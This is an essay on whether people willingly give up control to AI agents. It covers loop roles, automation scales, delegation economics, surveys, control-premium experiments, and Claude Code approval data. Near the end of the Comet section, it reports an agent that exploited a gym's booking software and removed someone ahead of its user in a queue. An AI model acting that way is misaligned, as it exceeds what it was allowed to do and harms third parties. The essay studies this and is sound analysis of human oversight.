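# Will people willingly give up control to autonomous machines? Oversight, convenience and the cost of supervision

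## What it means to give up control

Human control of automated systems is people's ability to decide what machines do on their behalf, and to stop or correct them when something goes wrong. Engineers and psychologists have studied it for decades in aircraft, factories and remotely operated vehicles. The subject now also includes AI agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them act, for instance by running code, sending messages or making payments. Individuals, firms and governments are handing more and more decisions to such systems, and observers disagree about whether people do this willingly.

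Imagine a company that uses an AI agent to pay its invoices. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and prepares the transfer. In the first year, a clerk approves every payment before the agent sends it. In the second year, the agent pays on its own, while the clerk watches a running list of payments and halts any that look wrong. From the third year, nobody watches the payments. The finance director sets a budget and some rules, and reads a quarterly report.

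The company delegates whenever it lets the agent make or carry out a decision in the clerk's place, so delegation grows from year to year. Oversight is a person's ability to understand, stop, correct or reverse what the system does. Supervision is the human work of checking the system, which takes the clerk's time and costs the company money. A company can pay for a lot of supervision and get little oversight if the clerk clicks "approve" on invoices she can't judge. With good alarms and reversible payments, it might get a lot of oversight from a few hours' work.

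Engineers describe a person's role by its relation to the loop, the repeating cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A person in the loop approves each action, as the clerk does at first. A person on the loop watches and steps in when needed. A person over the loop sets goals and reviews overall results, as the finance director does in the third year. Writers on autonomous weapons also speak of a human out of the loop, meaning that no human action is involved. The director stays over the loop only as long as she can change something in response to what she reads.

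### Formal and real control

The clerk has the right to refuse any payment, but she may not control the payments in practice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Their examples were shareholders with limited control over their board and top executives who often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. Similarly, a person overseeing a machine has formal control if they have the right to decide, and real control if they have the knowledge, time and means to change the outcome.

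Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose among projects whose payoffs neither of them knows at first. By making an effort the superior learns the payoffs with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns them with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project she likes best, worth *B* to her. An uninformed superior accepts what an informed subordinate proposes, since a blind choice could turn out much worse. She can then expect only a fraction *α* of *B*, where *α* measures how closely his interests match hers. If *g(E)* is the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

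*EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)*

The middle term covers the cases in which she approves what he has decided. With *e* fixed, her best level of effort satisfies *g′(E) = (1 − αe)B*. Each extra bit of effort is harder for her than the last, so she checks less as the subordinate becomes better informed or his aims come closer to hers. A superior with a good subordinate therefore gives up real control for sensible reasons, while keeping her formal control.

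In the invoice case, suppose the agent makes a proposal for every invoice, but the clerk learns enough to judge only one payment in twenty. The agent then effectively decides the other 95 percent, although she approves all of them. Aghion and Tirole expected overload and urgency to shift real authority to subordinates in this way, because a superior who oversees too many activities has little time to learn about each and ends up endorsing many projects that are bad for her. They were writing about human subordinates, who want perks and careers, but their argument depends only on a gap in information and an imperfect match of objectives, and both can exist between a company and its software. The argument also doesn't require the clerk to make any mistake of judgement, such as automation bias, the habit of following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

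Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, raised the same difficulty for AI agents. A person who understands nothing about an agent's work can still satisfy a rule that requires only a yes or no. His example is a coding agent that asks a programmer to approve a command whose consequences the programmer cannot realistically assess in the time available. He accepts that a one-word approval may follow real deliberation, provided the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it.

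### Degrees of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a ten-level scale of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens developed the scale into a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The levels are as follows, with the invoice agent added as an example.

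| Level | What the computer does | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The clerk does everything by hand |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Lists every possible treatment of an invoice |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Leaves "pay" and "query" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends payment |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Pays once the clerk agrees |
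| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Pays after two hours unless the clerk objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Pays, then adds the payment to the clerk's list |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Pays, and answers queries about single payments |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Pays, and selects what to report |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Pays, with no report and no way to step in |

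The approving clerk is at level 5. The watching clerk is at level 6 if each payment is held for her to check, and at level 7 if she sees it after the money has gone, which is a much weaker position when a supplier can refuse to return it. The quarterly report could belong to level 7, 8 or 9, and might look much the same in each case. If it lists every payment, the director is at level 7 with a long delay. If it gives totals and she has to ask for the rest, she is at level 8. If the agent chooses what to mention, she is at level 9.

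Parasuraman and colleagues also split a system's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. In the first year, the company's agent already gathers and analyses information on its own, so level 5 describes only the choice of whether to pay. The clerk bases that choice on a match the agent has made.

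A newer scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), sorts AI agents by the user's role. In order of rising agent autonomy, the roles are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts these levels and ties higher autonomy to stricter governance. An important change comes between collaborator and consultant, because a collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time, while a consultant may only be able to pause the agent, comment, or ask for changes.

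Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. The same model with the same tools can consult its user before every step or run by itself. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and little agency. The invoice company therefore has two separate choices to make: how closely the clerk follows the agent, and whether the agent may do things like change a supplier's bank details. On this view, the company moves from supervision by the clerk to a quarterly report only if somebody decides to make that change, however skilful the agent becomes.

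### When a handover is willing

A decision to hand over control is willing only if it is informed, chosen and revocable. The people who give up control must know what they are giving up, including how often the system fails and how much harm its failures do. They must have a real alternative, so that refusing would not ruin them. They must also be able to take control back without undue difficulty. A company easily meets these conditions if it moves its clerk from approving to watching after a year of good records, and keeps her trained in case it changes its mind.

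Such steps become a problem when they add up. Suppose that in January the company exempts payments under €100 from approval and finds no errors. In March it raises the limit to €500, and in the autumn to €5,000. By the next summer no payment needs approval. Each step passes the test, because the finance director has seen the agent's record, could have said no, and can restore the old limit by changing one setting.

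Meanwhile the clerk has moved to another job, nobody else has learned to recognise a forged invoice, and the company has rebuilt its purchasing around the agent's speed. The director can still undo the latest step in a minute, but undoing all of them would require a new hire, months of training and slower payments to every supplier. She never weighed having a clerk approve everything against getting a report once a quarter, because at each step she compared the new limit only with the one before it. She had good information about each step but little about their combined effect.

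She could still make the handover willing after the fact if she reviews the whole arrangement, learns what taking back control would require, and decides to keep the arrangement while taking back control is still practical. If she waits to review it until she can no longer take back control, she can approve of the result but cannot really choose it. Researchers on AI risk use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a similar accumulation across a whole society.

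### From Wiener to Joy

The worry is much older than AI agents. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living organisms and machines, argued against the popular belief that people can always intervene in a machine's operation because they made it. He pointed to draughts-playing programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He thought people might eventually understand such a machine, but their criticism could come too late to matter, just as a driver can react too late to avoid hitting a wall.

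His argument was about information as well as speed. He compared the human supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. The power to switch a machine off is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to use it. In another of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The director with her quarterly report is in a similar position, because an error in the first week of the quarter can recur for about twelve weeks before the report reaches her.

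Wiener also doubted that a helper could be both wholly intelligent and wholly obedient. His example was the clever Greek slave, who must often have dominated his duller Roman master. He concluded that where people cannot interfere in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Forty years later, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought the question to a wide readership. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would endanger the human species. He quoted at length a passage on dependence from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kilty (2000) noted this choice of source in *Bill Joy's Fears*, an early and disappointed reply. Kaczynski thought humanity could easily "drift into a position of such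 dependence on the machines" that refusing their decisions would no longer be a realistic option. He did not predict that people would hand over power voluntarily or that machines would seize it. Such a drift would repeat the invoice company's history on a larger scale, and it would fail the test on revocability. The passage is conjecture, and Kaczynski offered no measurements of how fast the drift would be or whether anything would stop it.

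### A forecast from 2022, and four answers

In the summer of 2022, the Pew Research Center and Elon University (2023) asked internet experts and "highly engaged netizens" whether, by 2035, designers would build smart machines, bots and AI systems so that people could easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Fifty-six percent said no and 44 percent said yes. The organisers describe those who said yes as people who "hope or expect" this outcome, so the 44 percent includes hopes as well as predictions. The respondents answered before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and they were judging what designers would build, not what users would want.

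The pessimists mostly argued that powerful companies and states have little incentive to give individuals more control, that people value convenience and will go on letting opaque systems decide for them, and that the technology is too complex and changes too fast for users to assert themselves. Optimists argued that people and their tools have always adapted to each other to most people's benefit, with the help of regulation and new social norms, and that firms will protect human agency because customers demand it. Others expected people to have more control in some settings and less in others.

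The written replies, together with some later work, contain four distinct answers to the question of willingness.

Some respondents expect people to hand over control gladly. A public policy professional at an AI initiative told Elon University that people in 2035 will be able to keep a degree of control if they want it, but may no longer care. The respondent compared this to a hospital visit, where the patient decides but the doctors supply the options. If the machine's advice is nearly always very good, the user is left with "the free will to make slightly worse decisions", a quip borrowed from the novelist Stanisław Lem. In Pew Research Center's *Expert essays on human agency and digital life*, the futurist Jamais Cascio describes a scenario in which people know they are not in control and like it that way, since humans are bad at complex and long-term decisions. He considered this unwise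 with the systems of the time. Marcus Foth called it "absolutely a good thing" if the humans now in control were no longer making the decisions in 2035.

Others think people will keep control wherever it matters. Raymond Perrault, who led the AI Center at the research institute SRI International for three decades, said the need for human control depends on the risk that the system is wrong and the consequences of a bad decision. He could imagine people delegating simple investments, but not letting an AI system decide which house they should buy or fully automating life-and-death decisions in medicine. An internet pioneer among the anonymous respondents expected liability to slow the handover, because whoever makes a decision can be held responsible for it, and software developers can neither insure against that risk nor earn enough to bear it.

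A third view is that people will lose control without ever choosing to. Kaczynski predicted this, and Cascio thought the most common scenario of 2035 would be a milder form, in which people believe they are in control and choose freely, but only from the options a system gives them. He thought this would happen without anyone intending harm, because simple systems leave out whatever their designers thought obviously wrong or could not easily put into code. A Canadian professor of computer science feared the combined effect of many seemingly insignificant decisions that technology suggests. Paul Saffo, a Silicon Valley forecaster, warned that those who manage the machines will grant people "just enough agency to keep you from noticing your captivity".

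The remaining answer is that people will keep control by supervising at a higher level. Lia DiBello told Pew Research Center that technology has always freed people for higher-order decisions by taking over mundane mental work, citing satellite navigation as an example. In a recent case from his own practice, Lumbroso had AI systems build a whole mobile application. He knew exactly what it was for but nothing about the programming language or the architecture. The systems returned screenshots and a reason for each choice, and he tested whether users could do what the specification promised. He could verify that the application served its purpose, but he could only read and dispute the technical reasons, not verify them. He presents this as one practitioner's illustration and grants that a skilled person might also have got good results from a capable model by other methods. On this view,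 the finance director has given up making the payments but still controls the spending, as long as she can check for herself whether the right suppliers received the right sums.

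## How much people value control, and what they hand over

Most American adults want more control over AI than they think they have. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, and asked how much control they thought they had "in whether artificial intelligence (AI) is used in your life". Fifty-seven percent answered "not too much" or "none", while 13 percent answered "a great deal" or "quite a bit". Given two descriptions of how they might feel about this, 61 percent chose "I'd like more control over how AI is used in my life", 17 percent said they were comfortable with the amount they had, and 21 percent were not sure. In August 2024, 55 percent wanted more control.

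The same people were more open to help from AI. Thirteen percent would let it assist them a lot with their "day-to-day tasks and activities", 60 percent a little, and 27 percent not at all. Pew also asked whether they would ever trust AI to make important decisions for them. Fifty-four percent said no, down from 63 percent a year earlier, and 13 percent said yes. The "yes" share had not grown over that year, while more people were unsure.

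In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked a narrower question about medicine. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports that 63 percent of respondents wanted more say over whether AI is used in their healthcare, and 53 percent thought they had little or no say. Because the subject is different, the 63 percent can't be read as a continuation of the earlier rise from 55 to 61 percent. Professional knowledge of AI doesn't seem to remove the wish for control. Pew's *Artificial intelligence in daily life* found that AI experts and the public both largely want more control.

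People are using AI more and more. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49 percent said they used chatbots, compared with 33 percent in 2024, when Pew worded the question differently. About a quarter used them every day, and a fifth had used them to get medical advice. Yet 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 40 percent expected it to harm society over the next 20 years, while 16 percent expected it to do good. Adults under 30 used AI more than older adults, but they were also the most likely to expect harm, at 48 percent.

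Wanting control over AI while handing tasks to it need not be hypocritical. The phrase "how AI is used in my life" covers what lenders, hospitals and employers do with AI as well as what people do with it themselves. In the 2025 survey, 57 percent said they would feel more negative about applying for a loan if an AI program made the decision. Someone can object to that and still happily let an agent book her flights. Executives may mean something different by control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that 86 percent of business leaders think full ownership and control of their AI systems, data and models should be a priority, which concerns their position towards suppliers and competitors more than whether anyone checks the output. The post also reports that voters tend to worry more about economic disruption than about AI falling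 out of human control, but it gives neither sample sizes nor question wording.

### Putting a price on control

The 61 percent who told the survey they wanted more control did not have to spend an evening in their phone's settings, pay extra for a human adviser or wait longer for a test result. Actual choices require people to give up something else they want, so economists have tried to measure the control premium, which is the expected gain a person forgoes to make a decision personally.

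People often keep a decision because they think they will do it better, so keeping it doesn't always show that they value control itself. A driver who refuses to hand over the wheel may enjoy driving, or may just believe that the passenger is a bad driver.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) separated the desire for control from people's confidence in their own answers. Participants could bet on either their own answer to a quiz question or a partner's, and they also stated how likely each answer was to be right. A participant who gives herself a 60 percent chance and her partner 65 percent would bet on her partner if she cared only about money. Betting on herself would give up about 8 percent of her expected winnings, and a belief in her own superiority could not explain that choice, because she rated her partner more likely to be right. Given their stated beliefs,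 participants who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of decisions, but they did so in 64.9 percent. On average, they were willing to sacrifice between 8 and 15 percent of their expected earnings to keep control.

That method works only if people report their beliefs accurately. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used a method that doesn't need those reports. In their game, which is much like Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior either keeps a decision or hands it to a subordinate, and whoever decides also chooses how much effort to put in. More effort makes success more likely. The superior had to name the lowest effort from the subordinate at which she would hand over the decision. At that level, she should be indifferent between keeping control and giving it up.

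Her answer defines two gambles, one that she faces if she keeps control and one that she faces if she delegates at her own threshold. Later in the session, the experimenters presented both to her as plain lotteries, with no decision right attached, and asked how much certain money each was worth to her. Someone who valued the decision right only for the money it brought would value both lotteries equally. On average, participants valued the delegation lottery about 17 percent more than the control lottery. They had demanded better odds from a subordinate than from themselves, and the difference shows how much they valued being in charge. Attitudes to risk can't explain the gap, since the same person priced both lotteries.

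These experiments are good evidence that people won't gladly hand over everything, but they also suggest a limit. A premium of 8 to 17 percent can lead people to keep a decision for themselves when a machine is slightly better or cheaper, but not for long if the machine does the job at a tenth of the price. The figures come from laboratory experiments with small stakes, however, and in both experiments the alternative to deciding for oneself was relying on another person. Part of the premium might reflect a reluctance to depend on somebody else's effort or knowledge, which people may feel more or less strongly towards a machine.

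### Aversion, appreciation and a slight adjustment

Psychologists disagree about whether people hold machines to a different standard. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants bet on forecasts, such as predictions of how well business students would do, based on their applications. Participants who had first watched the algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had also seen it do better than the human. The paper's title became the name for this preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs better, which typically appears after people see the algorithm err.

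Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency, which they called "algorithm appreciation". Their participants made an estimate, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The effect weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did.

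Both results can be true, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes and Logg's had not. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) adds that some studies told participants more about the human expert than about the algorithm, which biased the comparison in the human's favour. The paper proposes dropping "algorithm aversion" as a label for a general dislike of machines, but accepts that people do reject algorithms under particular conditions.

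Seeing errors matters more to the question of control than the name does. If people become cautious only after watching a system fail, they will be least cautious with systems whose failures they don't notice. The finance director of the invoice company would lose confidence in her agent after seeing one double payment, but not after a hundred small overpayments that never reached her report.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey looked for a way to make people accept an algorithm they knew to be imperfect. Participants forecast students' scores on a standardised test and could choose between their own forecasts and the algorithm's. Many more chose the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts. In one experiment, the researchers capped the adjustment at 2, 5 or 10 percentile points, and participants liked the algorithm about equally in all three cases,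 so they seemed to want some control without caring how much.

Participants who could move the algorithm's forecast by only 2 points had almost no real control, in the sense of power to change the outcome. If the algorithm placed a student at the 40th percentile who in fact reached the 80th, a participant who knew better could only reduce the error from 40 points to 38. Anyone who valued the adjustment for its effect on the forecast should have preferred a limit of 10 points to one of 2. Participants' indifference between the two limits suggests that they enjoyed taking part, or disliked being shut out.

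The participants knew how little they could change, so it would be unfair to call this a trick. They also forecast better than those who rejected the algorithm and relied on themselves, because the algorithm was the better forecaster. A company could offer the same limited control over a bad algorithm, and the experiment gives no reason to think that people would then demand more. The clerk who can correct the reference line on a payment but not the amount may well feel more in control than a clerk who can change nothing.

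### Trading a say for a better result

Schaap and colleagues made people weigh control directly against results. Each participant compared a human expert with an algorithm. Either could offer the final say or decide alone, and either could promise high or low benefits. The participants then marked on a seven-point scale which they would choose. In the first experiment, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income, at an estimated return of 3 or 21 percent. In the second, 210 people had a real £1 to invest. In the third, 210 people imagined a dating service that matched them with 75 or 95 percent accuracy. (These samples add up to 631, although the paper's abstract gives 841.)

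The table shows how much of the variation in people's preferences each factor accounted for. In each pair, the first figure is for what the algorithm offered and the second is for what the human expert offered.

| Experiment | Benefits | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, imagined | 25.5% / 20.1% | 1.4% / 2.0% |
| Investment, £1 of real money | 24.8% / 21.4% | 0.5% / 0.0% |
| Dating, imagined | 10.1% / 7.5% | 14.8% / 13.3% |

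Control had no statistically significant effect when real money was involved, but it mattered more than accuracy in the dating experiment. Participants showed a slight general preference for humans in the dating experiment and none in the two investment experiments.

A £1 stake is too small to support Schaap and colleagues' conclusion that agency is unimportant when people pick someone to decide with real stakes. The two promised returns differed by 18 pence, the investment supposedly lasted about a minute, and having control meant being able to press a button marked "ABORT!" before the purchase. Such a veto is worth little to anyone who has already agreed to the investment. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a large control premium. The two agents promised the same return in half of the conditions, so a participant with even a slight preference for the final say could have had it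 there without giving up any promised return.

The dating result has two possible explanations. People may care more about deciding for themselves when the decision concerns who they are, which is close to the researchers' view. But they may also think that having the final say will get them a better date. Everyone agrees that 21 percent is better than 3 percent, but only the user knows whom she finds attractive, whatever accuracy the service claims. Unlike the two economic experiments, this one didn't separate liking control from expecting a better result. In either case, people seem likely to keep decisions where success depends on their own taste and hand over those where anyone can judge the result.

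### What people say they would delegate

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for AI agents. The study surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026 on 45 uses of agents, five in each of nine areas of life. Each respondent judged one randomly chosen use from each area, which gave 2,601 answers. The survey told respondents to suppose that an AI system could do the task completely, then asked, "how much of the task would you want it to do?"

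Fifteen percent of the answers were "the entire amount", 16 percent were "none", and the other 69 percent were in between. Respondents wanted the most automation in travel and communication, and the least in mental health and emotional support, where 32 percent of answers were "none". They were divided on personal finance, where 17 percent of answers were "the entire amount" and 19 percent were "none". On average, they trusted a human worker or a human working with an AI more than an AI agent alone.

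Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of wanting more automation. People who expected savings or had already used AI for the same task also tended to want to delegate more, while those who feared that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less of it. Privacy concerns made no difference after adjusting for the other factors. A single survey can't show whether people with experience want more automation because it went well or tried it early because they already wanted it.

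Respondents who wanted at least some automation also described how the agent should work. One wanted it to find a time for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues read such answers as a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and a person keeps the final decision. Their own count supports this only modestly. In two-thirds of the usable answers, people asked for help or collaboration, and in 48 percent they asked the agent to carry out the task itself, but in only 8.8 percent did they explicitly keep a right to review, approve or override. Nobody had asked these people whether they wanted to check the work, so not mentioning that right doesn't mean they would give it up. Most people may assume they can step in and not think to ask for it.

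The sample also favours AI, since all respondents had used it before and 62 percent had a positive attitude to it. Workers in general may want to keep more control than these respondents. Wheeler and colleagues cite an audit of 844 occupational tasks by Shao and colleagues. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human agency than experts thought technically necessary.

In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed seven short videos to each of 56 participants at the Politecnico di Milano, most of them computer science students. For each video, participants answered a question about the order of events, then saw an answer attributed to an AI system. They rated their trust in the system and said how they would handle a similar task in future. In 58.7 percent of the 392 trials, they said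 they would use the AI but verify its output independently. They said they would reject its help in 29.1 percent and delegate fully in 12.2 percent.

Participants often chose not to delegate fully even when they reported high trust. When they gave one of the two highest trust ratings, they chose to verify or reject 79 percent of the time. At the highest rating, they delegated fully in 27 of 64 trials.

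These students said they would supervise closely, but they were stating an intention about a task that never came, so it took no more effort than answering a survey question. Checking a real summary means watching the video again, which removes much of the reason for asking for a summary. People also tend to find an interface less pleasant when it makes them think before accepting an AI's advice. The study hints that repetition might make people intend to delegate more. With each successive task, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22 percent, which would more than triple them between the first task and the seventh. Trust did not show a similar rise. The researchers treat this as exploratory, because learning, comfort with the system and tiredness could all have produced it.

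They also tested something close to Dietvorst's slight adjustment. Half of the participants received the AI's answer with an editable diagram of the events in the video. All 28 of them used the diagram, and 16 changed or deleted something. They were also more willing to delegate than the others, but there was no reliable sign that their delegation matched their trust any better. The groups were small and uneven, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but it points in the same direction as the earlier finding that people are more willing to delegate when they can intervene.

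Whether people hand over control for good reasons depends on what they believe about the machine. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied 240 people who checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images with a simulated AI whose accuracy was set differently for each task. Participants decided whether to accept the AI's output largely based on how accurate they believed it was, but they carried those beliefs from one task to the next. If they rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points better at the start of the next. They then corrected their beliefs at about half the rate that the evidence justified. A company whose agent had matched invoices well for a year might therefore trust it too readily to negotiate with suppliers, a decision that would be voluntary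 and reversible but poorly informed.

### What Comet's users handed over

The best check on these intentions is what people do. Comet is a web browser with a built-in AI agent, made by the search company Perplexity. The Indian Express reported on a study of hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions between July and October 2025, which recorded what Comet's users asked the agent to do. The researchers counted an interaction as "agentic" only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application, so ordinary searches were left out.

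The tasks were mostly mundane, such as researching and editing documents, looking for products and managing account settings. Fifty-five percent of the agentic queries were for personal use, 30 percent for work and 16 percent for education. People were evidently willing to let an agent act in their name, at least in small matters. This evidence comes from what they did rather than from their answers to hypothetical questions.

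The study is large but has important limits. Comet was new, and its early adopters were probably keener on technology than most people. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that the agent's use is concentrated in knowledge-intensive occupations, and that studies of several AI products find more use in richer countries. Perplexity, which gains if agents look popular, supplied the data, and its employees were among the study's authors. A record of requests also can't show which tasks people kept for themselves, or why.

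Data on Comet use can't show how much oversight users wanted. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Comet runs on its own once started, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before sensitive operations. Someone who wants Comet to find a product must therefore let it search its own way or not use it. Logs from coding agents, whose users can often choose whether to approve each step, come closer to measuring that preference.

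Many people may never even face a clear choice about whether to use an agent. Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor at Wharton, told The Indian Express that consumers may learn to delegate more as companies build new features into products people already use. Something similar has already happened with search. In the February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 60 percent of US adults read the AI summaries above their search results, and another 10 percent did not know whether they had.

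People who choose to delegate may not know what they have handed over. The newspaper describes an Australian man who told his agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. He said the agent exploited weaknesses in the gym's software, reserved places weeks before bookings opened and removed someone ahead of him in the queue.

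## How users of AI agents stop approving each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes a task in ordinary language, then reads files, edits code and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, its default settings made it ask the user's permission for each action. On several of Anthropic's subscription plans, an automated check now decides whether to allow each action unless the user chooses otherwise. Claude Code is probably the best-documented case of people giving up step-by-step approval, because Anthropic has published figures on each stage of the change, though nearly all of the figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

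### Approving less and interrupting more

Users who disliked the prompts could turn them off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 percent of sessions ran on full auto-approval, where the agent never stopped to ask permission. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

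Interruptions became more common too. Users with about ten sessions behind them interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in around 9 percent. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

Anthropic thinks the rise in auto-approval shows people changing how they oversee an agent as it becomes familiar, rather than abandoning oversight. New users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, they have moved from in the loop to on the loop. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the same data, gives a less favorable account, in which experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

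Interruptions are a poor measure of attention. A user who interrupts 9 percent of turns may have watched all of the others or none of them. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), and next most often because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17 percent). They could do either without having noticed a dangerous action. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

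Both rates group users by experience, so they don't show whether the people who turned off the prompts are the same people who interrupt more. The heaviest users are also unusual. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the February publication had averaged about five a day. If these users preferred auto-approval from the start, part of the increase comes from that preference rather than from what they learned by using the agent.

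Watching an agent can also be hard work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Instructions from experts in the subject led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, so a user has to be quick to stop a bad action. But the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from 25 minutes the previous autumn, and few people are likely to watch a screen for that long.

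### How developers say they check

Developers can also supervise an agent without approving each action. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits in advance, planned with the agent, monitored it as it worked and reviewed the results afterwards. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A developer who answers fewer prompts could still keep the same degree of oversight by doing more before or after the agent acts.

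In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of compensation in a survey of 203 developers, most of whom used Claude Code. Fifty-seven percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, as Anthropic's explanation would predict. But developers who gave their agents more autonomy did not report more safeguards, such as restricted access or extra human review. They also more often approved requests without close review. The researchers compared autonomy in 11 development activities with approval habits for seven types of action, and found this pattern in 48 of the 77 combinations. Only 20 percent of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

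Developers reported these habits themselves, and the comparison doesn't measure how attentively the high-autonomy group watched its agents. It weakens the monitoring explanation but doesn't rule it out.

The same survey shows that people can closely supervise one part of an agent's work while neglecting another. About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other respondents, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code doesn't replace reviewing the actions, because an agent that reads a password file or deletes data may leave no trace in the code it delivers.

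Ignorance of the risks doesn't seem to explain the habit. Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many requests they approve. For six of the seven types of action, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approval without close review than others did.

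### What a 97 percent approval rate shows

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans. The company concluded that many people click through prompts by reflex. Researchers call the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention as they answer one permission request after another. Claude Code can prompt a user dozens or hundreds of times a day.

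A high approval rate alone proves nothing about attention, because most requests are harmless. Suppose the invoice agent proposes 1,000 payments, two of which are fraudulent. A clerk who catches both and approves the rest has an approval rate of 99.8 percent, while a clerk who reads nothing has a rate of 100 percent. More generally, let *p* be the share of requests that are bad, *c* the share of bad requests that the reviewer stops, and *f* the share of good requests that she stops by mistake. Her approval rate is

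*1 − pc − (1 − p)f*

With *p* at 0.2 percent, the approval rates of a user who catches everything and one who catches nothing differ by 0.2 percentage points. A few needless rejections would hide that difference. The February study estimated that 0.8 percent of agents' actions on Anthropic's public interface for developers were irreversible. Someone who rejected all of those and nothing else would still approve more than 99 percent of actions.

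Rejecting plans more often than commands doesn't prove that users are fatigued either. In the analysis of 400,000 sessions, an AI classifier attributed about 70 percent of planning decisions to the user, but only 20 percent of decisions about how to carry out the plan. People who care what the agent builds but leave the method to it would reject many plans and few commands, even if they read both equally closely.

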